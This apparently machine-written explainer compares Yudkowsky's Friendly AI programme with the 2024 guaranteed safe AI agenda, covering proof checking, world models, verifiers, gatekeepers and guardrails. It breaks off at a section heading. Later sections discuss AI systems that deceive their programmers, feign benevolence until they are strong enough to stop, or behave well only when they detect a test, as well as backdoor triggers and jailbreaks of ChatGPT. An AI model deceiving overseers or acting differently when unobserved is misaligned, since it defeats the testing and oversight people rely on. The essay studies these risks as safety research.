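# Guaranteed safe AI and the older hope for a provably Friendly AI

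## What were the two programmes, and how are they connected?

Friendly AI and guaranteed safe AI are two research programmes, begun about two decades apart, that set out to use mathematics to support the safety of very capable AI systems. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the older programme, using "Friendly AI" to mean an AI far more capable than people that reliably acts for their good. He developed the idea at a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Guaranteed safe AI dates, under that name, from 2024, when seventeen researchers from universities, companies and a British government agency published a joint position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. A verifier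 checks the system against a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable), relative to a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings).

Both groups had much the same fear, that a machine smarter than its makers would pursue something slightly different from what they meant, but they were working in very different circumstances. In 2001 nobody knew how to build general intelligence, and Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would design an AI's goals deliberately. By 2024 the strongest systems were neural networks, which learn from data and whose inner workings even their makers mostly cannot interpret.

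### What a proof about a program is

Computer programs are precise enough that one can prove theorems about them. For example, to test a program that sorts numbers, one runs it on a few thousand lists and checks the results. To prove the program correct, one starts from a mathematical description of what each instruction does, states the requirement exactly (the output holds the same numbers as the input, in ascending order), and derives the requirement from the description. The proof covers every possible list, not just the ones tested.

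Computer scientists call this formal verification, and it is an ordinary though expensive part of engineering. According to Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), chip designers were routinely using automatic provers by 2000. Specialists have also proved properties of an entire operating-system core, seL4, with enormous effort. But a proof does not show that the description was right or the requirement wise. A sorting program with a flawless proof can still fail on a faulty memory chip, because the description assumed a working one.

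Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Written out in full, a proof is a string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it line by line. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a public library of formal mathematics, that takes only 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof requires a search, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If each symbol could take just two values, there would be 2⁴⁰ possible strings of 40 symbols, or about a trillion. A prover that could split the job into two lemmas of 20 symbols each would face only 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ strings, or about two million. Much of the skill in proving things, for both people and machines, is in finding such splits.

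The newer programme leans heavily on this asymmetry, because it means that one can accept a proof from a source one does not trust. The computer scientist George Necula built a security method on that fact in the late 1990s. Under his scheme, proof-carrying code, a program arrives together with a proof that running it will respect certain rules, and the receiving computer checks the proof before it runs anything. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same treatment for advanced AI: the AI may write the code and the proof, but never the checker. A deceitful superintelligence would gain nothing by lying at this point, since no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem provable in a sound system. (It might still gain a good deal from a badly written requirement.)

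In 2023, the open question was whether machines could find the proofs. The two authors were encouraged by the speed of progress. A language model had proved 56.5% of the Metamath theorems in 2020, and a later system had proved 82.6% in 2022. Both figures are now long out of date.

### Friendly AI, from 2001 to MIRI's change of course

The standard case in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, so it might pass from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours. It could then develop technologies that gave it potentially nearly absolute physical power.

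Yudkowsky reasoned about this like a bridge engineer, who designs a bridge to hold even if every vehicle on it is far heavier than expected. So he ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, and he assumed that nobody could hold the AI back by force. The first version to pass the human level would have to get there without any unrecoverable errors.

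In response, he asked for a certain kind of mind. He separated the *content* of Friendliness (making a particular decision correctly) from its *acquisition* (being able to learn what is right) and its *structure* (wanting to learn it), and he thought only the problem of structure was unique to the field. Programmers would certainly make mistakes, including philosophical ones, and a well-built AI would recognize and repair them, while a badly built one would defend them. He wanted an AI's Friendliness to be robust enough to survive radiation flipping bits in its memory, but he did not list mathematical proof among his requirements.

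For the content of the AI's goals, Yudkowsky provisionally favoured individual volition: the AI should cause no involuntary pain or death and try to fulfil people's requests. In 2004 he replaced this with a more ambitious target in the essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". The AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and act where those extrapolated wishes agree. The argument for this approach is that any fixed list of values will age badly. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues remark in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Yet most random changes to an AI's values would be worse than no change. The proposal therefore gives the AI an indirect instruction to do what we would tell it to do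 if we could reflect better.

That 2010 summary also shows where mathematical guarantees came into the programme. According to the summary, no one could guarantee how an AI's dealings with the world would turn out, but it expressed the hope of strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do. For example, inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can't show that it will beat Kasparov, but might show that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. Strong guarantees seemed possible because an AI's code runs on a computer chip, which is almost perfectly deterministic.

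The guarantee had to extend to the AI's changes to itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined an AI making a million successive changes to its code, none of them catastrophic. If each change independently carries a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive all of them is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the risk from each change would have to fall to about one in a hundred million. It is hard to imagine testing that could provide that much assurance, but a proof that the change preserves the goals could. The AI itself would produce a proof for each change.

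Would the AI want to bother? They thought so. Gandhi, offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, refuses it, because he does not now want people killed. Most goals should protect themselves in this way, provided that the AI can foresee correctly what a modification will do. (Later writers call the property reflective stability.)

From 2013 to about 2017, MIRI tried to formulate that proviso mathematically. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied "tiling agents", which build successors with the same goals, and encountered the Löbian obstacle, which is that a consistent proof system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, later titled "Agent Foundations", included this among other unsolved problems, such as how to reason about a successor too clever to predict and how to build an AI that accepts correction.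 From 2017 MIRI put its main effort into new research that it kept largely private. At the end of 2020 it announced that this research had mostly failed, and by early 2024 it had placed policy and public communication ahead of technical work.

### From the open agency architecture to the 2024 paper

The newer programme took shape as the older one was winding down. In December 2022 David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, posted *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early plan for an AI that would help end the period of acute danger without creating worse dangers. The plan separates jobs that a single trained network usually combines. Some AI services would help scientists build a model of the world that people could understand as well as they understand existing science. Others would help people state, in that model's terms, what they want and what they refuse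 to accept. A planner would search for policies. Before anything acted in the real world, a formal check would bound how badly a policy could turn out.

The plan rests on several hypotheses that might be false, such as the hypothesis that a model people can understand could also be accurate enough to be useful. Dalrymple replied that if any of them proved false, this would come to light before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. If he is right, the plan is much less risky than one that requires getting a seed AI right the first time.

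The phrase "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, known for his early books on nanotechnology, who set out the idea at length in *The Open Agency Model* in February 2023. He thought the AI-safety literature had fixed on a single powerful agent that both makes plans and carries them out, and that language models had made a different arrangement more natural. In this arrangement, some models propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out bounded tasks with budgets and deadlines. People direct a changing collection of systems, whereas the makers of a dominant agent might get only one chance to set its goals.

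Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro reached a similar position by a different route. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro is a computer scientist who had been writing about self-improving AI since at least 2007. In their 2023 manifesto, they trace the approach to Omohundro's 2013 paper on autonomous technology and Tegmark's 2018 talk on making AI intelligible. Their plan covers hardware as well as software. Powerful chips, drones and DNA synthesisers would all operate only with a valid proof that the requested action complies with the rules.

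In November 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple attended the British government's international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Each had an agenda of this general kind. In the acknowledgements of the 2024 paper, the four thank the summit's hosts because they learned there how similar their agendas were, which they call "a key causal factor" in the paper's creation. Dalrymple and colleagues present the paper as a record of this convergence, along with a taxonomy and a research plan. The agendas they gather go back to 2020 and include Christian Szegedy's work on translating informal mathematics into formal proofs and Sanjit Seshia's work on verifying systems with neural components. They don't claim that the three-part architecture is new, and they say its first example was arguably the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described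 in 1961.

### How much of the descent is on record

Dalrymple and colleagues refer very little to the Friendly AI programme in their 2024 paper. They cite *Creating Friendly AI* once, in a list of early warnings about advanced AI that starts with Samuel Butler in 1863 and includes Alan Turing. The work they build on or regard as related includes formal verification, program synthesis (automatically constructing programs that are correct from the outset), safety engineering, learning theory, automated planning and probabilistic programming. Only one heading there belongs to the older debate about superintelligence. It is "boxing", the attempt to keep an AI safe by restricting its channels to the world, and they mention it mainly to distinguish it from their own approach.

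Dalrymple and colleagues cite none of MIRI's papers on self-modification, and their reference list includes nothing on tiling agents, the Löbian obstacle or coherent extrapolated volition. The one paper they cite from the institute's agenda is "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky on AI systems that accept correction. They cite it as a source of properties that make a system safer but are not enough to make it safe. The label "Agent Foundations" also appears in a chart that ranks approaches by their world models but, unlike most of the labels around it, has no citation.

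Dalrymple says more about the connection in his earlier post. In a footnote, he explains that the plan represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of the usual single one. He notes that the same device is central to a 2013 result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász on how a system can reason consistently about its own probabilities. This is weaker evidence of descent than it looks, because he introduces the remark with "incidentally" and credits the device to several people who discovered it independently. His treatment of coherent extrapolated volition in the same footnote is more telling. He regards it as a possible long-term solution, and his own proposal as a stop-gap to hold off catastrophe while others work out the philosophy. According to an answer in the discussion below the post, the plan does not aim at extrapolated volition but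 at a formal property that limits some of the worst outcomes and secures a decent minimum, much as laws do.

The personal links are easier to document than the intellectual ones. The institute's 2010 summary cites Omohundro for the claim that many AI systems will tend to seek resources, a line of thought he had presented at the institute's 2007 conference. In 2023 Omohundro thanked Yudkowsky, Dalrymple and two people who had worked at the institute, Jessica Taylor and Michael Vassar, for helpful discussions. The opening page of *Creating Friendly AI* includes praise from Drexler, and the acknowledgements of the 2024 paper mention his open agency model. Joar Skalse, the paper's joint lead author, had earlier written with MIRI's Scott Garrabrant about AI systems that pick up unintended goals in training. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, which describes Yudkowsky's idea of designing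 friendliness in from the start, as Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* noted by early 2013.

So these people knew one another and had read one another's work. That does not show that the design of guaranteed safe AI came from Friendly AI, and formal verification was a mature field long before either. Unless a source records a direct influence, saying that the newer programme "inherits" something from the older one means only that their ideas are similar.

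The two programmes are alike in the problems they address. In 2001 Yudkowsky discussed an AI that, asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, turns the solar system into computing hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues open their 2024 case with the gap between what people specify and what they intend. They also worry about systems that recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Yudkowsky and colleagues had given a similar warning in 2010, that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

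The two programmes propose nearly opposite remedies. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave up on guaranteeing outcomes and hoped to guarantee motives. They rejected adding a "conscience module" to constrain an AI against its own preferences, and wanted an AI that prefers to be Friendly. Dalrymple and colleagues want to guarantee outcomes, relative to a world model, even if nobody can read the AI's motives. Yudkowsky would probably have seen this as an example of what he called the "adversarial attitude". His objection to that attitude was that once an AI stops wanting to be Friendly, its makers have already lost. He also doubted that anyone could write a law that would ensure a Friendly AI and whose observance a court could verify. Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking chips are an attempt at something very like such a law, but one that has to ensure much less.

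| | Friendly AI | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Content of the proof** | The AI pursues the goal its designers gave it and keeps that goal through every rewrite | Unacceptable effects never happen, or happen with a probability below a stated bound |
| **Object of the proof** | The AI's motives, and those of its successors | The AI's behaviour or output, relative to a world model |
| **Who supplies it** | The designers at the start, then the AI itself before each change to its code | Any capable prover, including an AI nobody trusts; a small trusted program checks the proof |
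| **Failure it guards against** | Goals that drift or break as the AI improves itself | Harmful action by a capable system, whatever its motives |

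## How is a guaranteed safe AI system supposed to work?

Suppose a small island town gets its electricity through one cable, which overloads if it carries more than 10 megawatts (MW). The town uses 7 MW in an ordinary hour and 11 MW in a peak hour. It also has a bank of batteries that stores up to two units of energy. Charging or discharging one unit takes an hour. Charging adds 2 MW to the load on the cable, and discharging removes 2 MW. Every hour a computer program, the controller, reads the current demand and the charge in the batteries, then charges them, discharges them or leaves them alone.

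In a peak hour the controller must discharge the batteries, which lowers the load on the cable from 11 MW to 9 MW. In an ordinary hour it can recharge them, since 7 MW plus 2 MW is still under the limit. If a run of peak hours empties the batteries, the cable will overload in the next peak hour whatever the controller does.

This is a simplified version of a serious application. In *Safeguarded AI*, his plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) named balancing electricity grids as a possible early demonstration.

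### What the verifier receives and returns

The verifier needs the controller, a world model and a safety specification.

The town's world model has seven states. Six of them combine a battery level (empty, half full or full) with a level of demand (ordinary or peak). The seventh is an overloaded cable. For each state and action, the model gives the possible next states and their probabilities. The batteries are predictable, but demand isn't. Suppose the town's records suggest that the chance of a peak in any evening hour is between 10% and 20%, and nobody knows what moves it within that range. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, which means that no single probability can be justified. So the model gives the whole range and allows the chance to vary within it from hour to hour.

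The safety specification is that the probability of an overload in the next four hours must be at most 2%, whichever probabilities in the range are the right ones. (That would still permit about seven overloads a year, so a real operator would ask for far less.)

Two controllers both start the evening with full batteries and discharge in every peak hour. The cautious controller recharges in every ordinary hour, while the thrifty controller waits until night, when electricity is cheaper. The chance of a peak is *p*.

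- The thrifty controller lets the cable overload if at least three of the four hours are peak hours. The probability of that is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, which is 0.37% if p is 10% and 2.72% if p is 20%.
- The cautious controller lets it overload only if three peak hours come in a row. The probability of that is p³ + (1 − p)p³, which is 0.19% if p is 10% and 1.44% if p is 20%.

The verifier has to use the worst case. It returns a bound of 2.72% for the thrifty controller, which fails, and 1.44% for the cautious one, which passes. If the model had returned a single compromise value of 15% for p instead of a range, the thrifty controller would have scored 1.2% and the town would have installed it.

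A short program can do these sums from scratch. For a much bigger system, that could take far too long, and the town might have to rely on a bound found by another program, perhaps an untrusted AI. The town would then want a proof certificate, which is a record of a proof that a small, simple program can check. For the cautious controller, twelve numbers are enough for a certificate, each an upper bound on the chance of an overload in the hours that remain.

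| Hours left | Batteries empty | Half full | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 23.2% | 5.28% | 1.44% |

The check doesn't depend on how anyone found these numbers. A peak hour moves the town one row up and one column to the left, and an ordinary hour moves it one row up and one column to the right. So each number must be at least 0.2 times the first destination's number plus 0.8 times the second's. (Full batteries stay full, an overload counts as 100%, and with no hours left the remaining risk is zero.) For full batteries with four hours left, the sum is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.8%, or exactly 1.44%. If a dishonest prover had written 1% in that box, the checker would have rejected it as too low.

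Dalrymple lists several established kinds of certificate that a prover could use. Some, such as the "reach-avoid supermartingale", work much like this table. They assign a number to every state and show that the number can't rise on average. When there are too many states to list, one can train a neural network to supply the numbers. In the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann calls these neural certificates and wants the programme's software to store and check them routinely.

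### The definition, in words and in symbols

Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI twice. The version in words, their Definition 3.1, allows for more than one world model or specification, and sets three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
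3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its surroundings that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the side of allowing for too much.

The condition on the verifier is looser than it looks. A proof certificate or a sound upper bound on the probability of failure meets it, but so does an "asymptotic guarantee", which means only that an estimate will approach the right answer given unlimited computing time. The estimate may be wrong at any point before then.

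A world model is necessary because most harms depend on more than a program's output. Without one, the town could verify that the controller never gives the command to charge during a peak hour, but not that the cable never overloads, because that also depends on the demand and on how the batteries respond. The model doesn't have to describe everything. It can leave out battery fires if the specification is only about the cable, but if the specification also ruled out fires, the system would fail the third condition until somebody added them to the model.

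Appendix B of the paper restates the definition in symbols. Here Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over X, and P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. The set of possible actions is A, the set of states of the world is S, and the set of possible observations is O.

- **A policy** π : (O × A)⋆ × O → Δ(A) takes everything that the system has observed and done so far, and returns probabilities for its next action.
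- **A world model** m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes and which state comes next.
- **A safety specification** ψ : Π × M → [0, 1] gives a score between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. (Π and M are the sets of all policies and all world models.)
- **A verifier** V : Π × M → P([0, 1]) computes or estimates that score, and returns a set of values.

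A guaranteed safe AI system is then a policy, world model, specification and verifier for which V(π, m) lies in some permissible set. In the town, π is the cautious controller, m returns all the distributions in which the chance of a peak lies between 10% and 20%, and ψ(π, m) is the worst-case probability of an overload, 0.0144. The verifier might return the interval from 0 to 0.0144, and the town permits any interval that stops at or below 0.02. The verifier may also keep running and return better and better estimates. (A footnote to the definition has the returned sets growing with time, where they should presumably shrink.)

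Under this definition, π can be anything from two lines of code to an enormous neural network, as long as someone can establish the bound.

The formal version in Appendix B leaves out the conditions in Definition 3.1 about society's criteria and the coverage of the world model. A model in which demand never peaks would satisfy Appendix B, and every controller would pass. Only the wording of Definition 3.1 rules out such a worthless guarantee, and no proof-checker can confirm that a system meets that definition.

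Dalrymple and colleagues also want a specification to be something an AI can satisfy completely, unlike a goal it maximises, in order to "relieve optimisation pressure". If the town told a powerful AI to make overloads as rare as possible, the AI would always have a reason to do more, perhaps by disabling people's heaters. With the 2% limit, it would no longer have that reason once it met the limit.

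### Three scales of ambition

Each of the three parts comes in weaker and stronger versions, which Dalrymple and colleagues rank by how much safety they would provide if built successfully.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
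| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from science | Natural language, with a black-box AI to interpret it | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models after a full audit by human experts | Hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
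| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | Formal rules that an AI composes from parts audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with a search guided by internal states |
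| 8 | | | Level 7 with a known limit on the error after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The big change in world models comes between levels 1 and 3, as their assumptions become open to inspection. A level 1 model is a black-box simulator, which might predict the town's demand very well, but nobody could see its assumptions. At level 2 the models set out causes and effects, and one can test the system that generates them by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists already use. At level 3 experts have audited the models in full, which they could do for the seven-state model of the town in an afternoon. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physics, meaning that it allows for everything the detailed physics allows. Level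 5 requires safety in every possible world. That suits a property like the correctness of a sorting program, but it's no use for the cable, because in some possible world the town uses 50 MW.

Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers build by hand at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, since few such models are derived from fundamental physics. They are more cautious about modelling people, because a model that accurately predicted human behaviour would amount to a general AI, and probably not a readable one. They suggest listing a set of actions each person might take and having the verifier check the specification against all of them. The range of 10% to 20% for peak demand is a crude version of this approach. One system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the society around it.

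Specifications are first written in formal language at level 3. The town's limit belongs there because a meter can measure an overload. Specifications are harder to write when they have to mention something no meter can measure, such as harm. At levels 4 to 6, neural networks can learn to recognise the concept, an AI can compose a definition from parts that people audit, or people can write the whole definition themselves. Level 7 amounts to what the older literature calls value loading, which means giving an AI everything people care about as its goal. Friendly AI needed something close to this from the start, whereas the newer programme's proponents hope that specifications several levels lower will be enough.

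Verifiers up to level 5 look for failures, and finding none puts no firm limit on the risk. From level 6 upwards, the verifier's answer has some mathematical relation to the truth. Suppose the town simulates many evenings with the chance of a peak at 20%, and counts the overloads under the cautious controller. In the long run the frequency will approach 1.44%, but knowing this isn't enough to decide how many evenings to simulate. Level 8 adds a limit on the likely error after a given number of simulations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, after 200,000 simulated evenings the chance that the measured frequency is off by more than half a percentage point is under one in 10,000. The table of twelve numbers reaches level 9 because it leaves no statistical error. It's also short enough for level 10, although Dalrymple and colleagues think level 9 is sufficient for formal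 proofs, since people need to understand only the checker.

The boundary of the guaranteed safe AI family is not quite settled. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. It sets no such threshold for world models or specifications, but classes particular research agendas as inside the family, on its edge or outside it. The verifier threshold is hard to reconcile with Definition 3.1, which admits asymptotic guarantees, because those are only at level 6 or 7. In a revised *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) also counts level 7 as a guaranteed safe method, and sets the programme's target for world models at levels 2 to 4.

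### Five versions of the idea

The agendas that Dalrymple and colleagues group together differ in what they would verify, and when.

Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, stays closest to existing engineering. His "verified AI" concerns systems such as self-driving cars, in which a few neural networks work alongside many ordinary parts. One can state formally that the car must not hit anyone, but nobody can write down exactly what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian, so the vision network has no formal requirement to meet. Seshia therefore writes the specification for the whole system, and he and his co-workers have developed methods for deriving a contract for each part from it. If the town's controller used a neural network to forecast demand, such a method might yield a minimum accuracy for the forecasts.

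Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs for the hardware too, because a verified controller is of little use if an intruder can replace the program or tamper with the chip. They would build devices from components that have their own proofs, starting with sensors and memory, and design chips to erase their cryptographic keys when tampered with.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful programs people put into use will mostly not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do the job, and other AI tools would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In the town, a network might discover the cautious rule after a million simulated evenings, and the batteries would run on two lines of code. They expect little loss of performance, because they think the special strength of neural networks is in learning a task rather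 than carrying it out. This is much easier to believe about batteries than about a language model. They concede that an AI may need human-like general intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late.

Dalrymple would keep the neural network and train it to be easier to verify. His workflow starts with copies of a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models available, and trains each copy further for a different job. Some copies discuss risks and benefits with the people affected, consult scientists, or read papers and data. They then propose changes to a shared store of world models and specifications. People audit every change, and Dalrymple limits these copies to roughly human-level ability. Other copies search for a proof that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below the limit under every plausible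 set of starting conditions. The proof search and the AI system that does the actual work could be far beyond human ability, because their output must pass a verified checker before it can affect the world. He calls the resulting safeguard a gatekeeper, and it lets an AI system act only if its behaviour has passed verification.

One sample specification in Dalrymple's thesis sets a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. If harm means an overload, both of the town's controllers, including the thrifty one, pass with a probability of zero, because every overload they fail to prevent would also have happened with the batteries idle.

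By May 2026, ARIA had given up part of this plan, cancelling the programme's machine-learning area and moving the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and proof. According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity, though energy dispatch remains a possibility.

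Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would check proposed actions while the system is running. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio (2024) considers a guardrail that uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any of several theories about the world. If three theories put the chance of a peak hour at 10%, 15% and 20%, they predict an overload under the thrifty controller's plan with probability 0.37%, 1.2% and 2.72%, respectively. A guardrail that uses the highest figure can't underestimate the danger, provided that the true theory is one of the three.

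*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a design called Scientist AI. Its world model generates causal theories that explain the available data and weights them by Bayesian probability. An "inference machine", in practice a neural network, then uses the theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. Scientist AI is designed to have no goals, and it keeps no memory between questions. When it is used as a guardrail for another AI, it estimates the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if the estimate is below a threshold. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

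Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker kind of guarantee than a proof. Their training objective has a single best solution, the correct probability according to the world model. More computing power should bring the network closer to that solution, but with any finite amount the network only approximates it. This would put the design at level 6 or 7 on the scale of verifiers, even though Dalrymple and colleagues name Bengio's agenda among the central examples of guaranteed safe AI. As a stopgap, Bengio and colleagues plan to build a guardrail by further training an existing frontier model, but they expect much stronger assurances from a system trained from scratch.

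Stuart Russell's "provably beneficial AI" treats the goal as uncertain. The idea can be made precise as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and an AI receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. The AI therefore does best by asking, watching and accepting correction. In the town, the controller would have to learn how the residents weigh cheap electricity against the risk of a blackout, instead of starting from a 2% limit. A verifier could then try to prove that the AI benefits the residents, given a model of how their behaviour reflects their preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that this model is fragile, because even unlimited data about what people do is usually compatible with several accounts of what they want. Of the five agendas, Russell's is the closest to Friendly AI, since its proof would have to show that the AI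 serves people's wishes, whatever those turn out to be.

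## Why ask for proof when testing is cheaper?

The island town could have tested its two controllers instead of verifying them. It could have installed the thrifty one, counted the overloads over a winter, and replaced it in spring if there were too many. Testing would have cost far less than a proof, and most engineering improves in roughly this way. It works because the town would survive an overload and learn from it. The argument for something stronger than testing starts from failures that would leave no survivors to learn from them.

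### The first critical try

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky traces most of the danger to one feature of the problem. His argument has four steps:

1. At some point somebody will run an AI that is able to kill everyone or seize control permanently. If it turns out to have the wrong goals, there will be no second attempt.
2. Every earlier experiment has to use an AI that can't do this, since an experiment that failed under the real conditions would itself be the catastrophe.
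3. An AI may behave differently once it is able to succeed.
4. Good behaviour in all the earlier experiments therefore doesn't settle what will happen on the first critical try, the first use of an AI able to cause irreversible catastrophe.

Yudkowsky has several grounds for expecting the change in behaviour. A more capable AI has options that a weaker one never had to consider. An AI that wants power may cooperate until it expects to win, as his institute had warned in 2010. And if capability rises sharply, several safeguards could fail at about the same time. He also offers a rough estimate. Suppose that deceiving the programmers is a typical problem of superintelligence, neither early nor late to appear. Then about half of all the problems will show up only after the AI has started deceiving people, which is a bad time to start looking for them. (This is a guess about the order of events,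 with no data behind it.)

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the same argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they describe the task as aligning an AI (giving it the goals its makers intend) Before it is able to kill its makers, in a way that still holds After it is able to. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion, but the borrower can work out that only the billion is worth stealing.

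Space probes are his main examples of how first tries go wrong. The engineers of the Viking 1 Mars lander had prepared for mistakes by letting it accept new software by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive a correction. NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve and built up during eleven months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth had reproduced.

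But irreversibility proves little on its own, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). Drinking from a bottle of water is also a critical try if the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough. So the argument also requires that failure is fairly likely and that safer conditions can't teach people enough. It therefore depends mostly on the idea that an AI will behave differently once it can win.

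### The case against relying on tests

The founders of guaranteed safe AI reach a similar conclusion by looking at how AI companies test their models. Before release, companies rely mainly on evaluations and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that these tests uncover real faults, but deny that finding none guarantees a model is safe. For example, evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

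Even a perfect test record is limited evidence of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That inference is a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of a clean record over the first million. Establishing the claim with 95% confidence would take about three million clean miles. The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

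Testing is even less reliable against attackers, who look for the inputs that testers missed. Someone could also plant a trigger in a model and make it cryptographically hard to find. In his short talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) extends this concern to a superintelligent adversary, or a person using a superintelligence. He thinks trying to prevent harm from such an opponent is not enough, and he wants the harm to be impossible under the laws of physics.

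Finally, a capable AI may recognise that it is in a test. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls this a huge difference between AI and almost every other field of engineering, since rockets and cars don't try to work out whether they are being tested. He asks readers to imagine a spacecraft whose software contains a variable that equals 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other computations, and nobody can inspect the code. Similarly, a town whose controller could tell the simulator from the real cable might run 200,000 flawless simulated evenings and still know very little about the first real one.

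Of these reasons, the worry about an AI that recognises a test comes from the older debate about superintelligence, and Tegmark's adversary is an old fear described in terms of computer security. Finite tests, changing conditions and human attackers are familiar to anyone who certifies aircraft or defends a network, and so is much of the remedy. Dalrymple and colleagues want to require developers to show that a system is safe, state their assumptions openly and meet a publicly agreed limit on how often accidents occur. These requirements don't depend on a single decisive moment, and they would be sensible for self-driving cars even if superintelligence were impossible.

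Dalrymple and colleagues also appeal to the history of bridges. They report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This suggests that calculating from a good theory is very valuable, but it's weak evidence for preferring proof to testing. Materials and inspection also improved between the two periods, and the comparison seems to be between new bridges and bridges in general. Civil engineers also developed their theory partly by studying collapses, and according to the first-critical-try argument, people won't be able to learn from repeated failures with superintelligence. Testing an AI also has a problem that load-testing a bridge doesn't, because the AI may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

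### Could gradual progress make a guarantee unnecessary?

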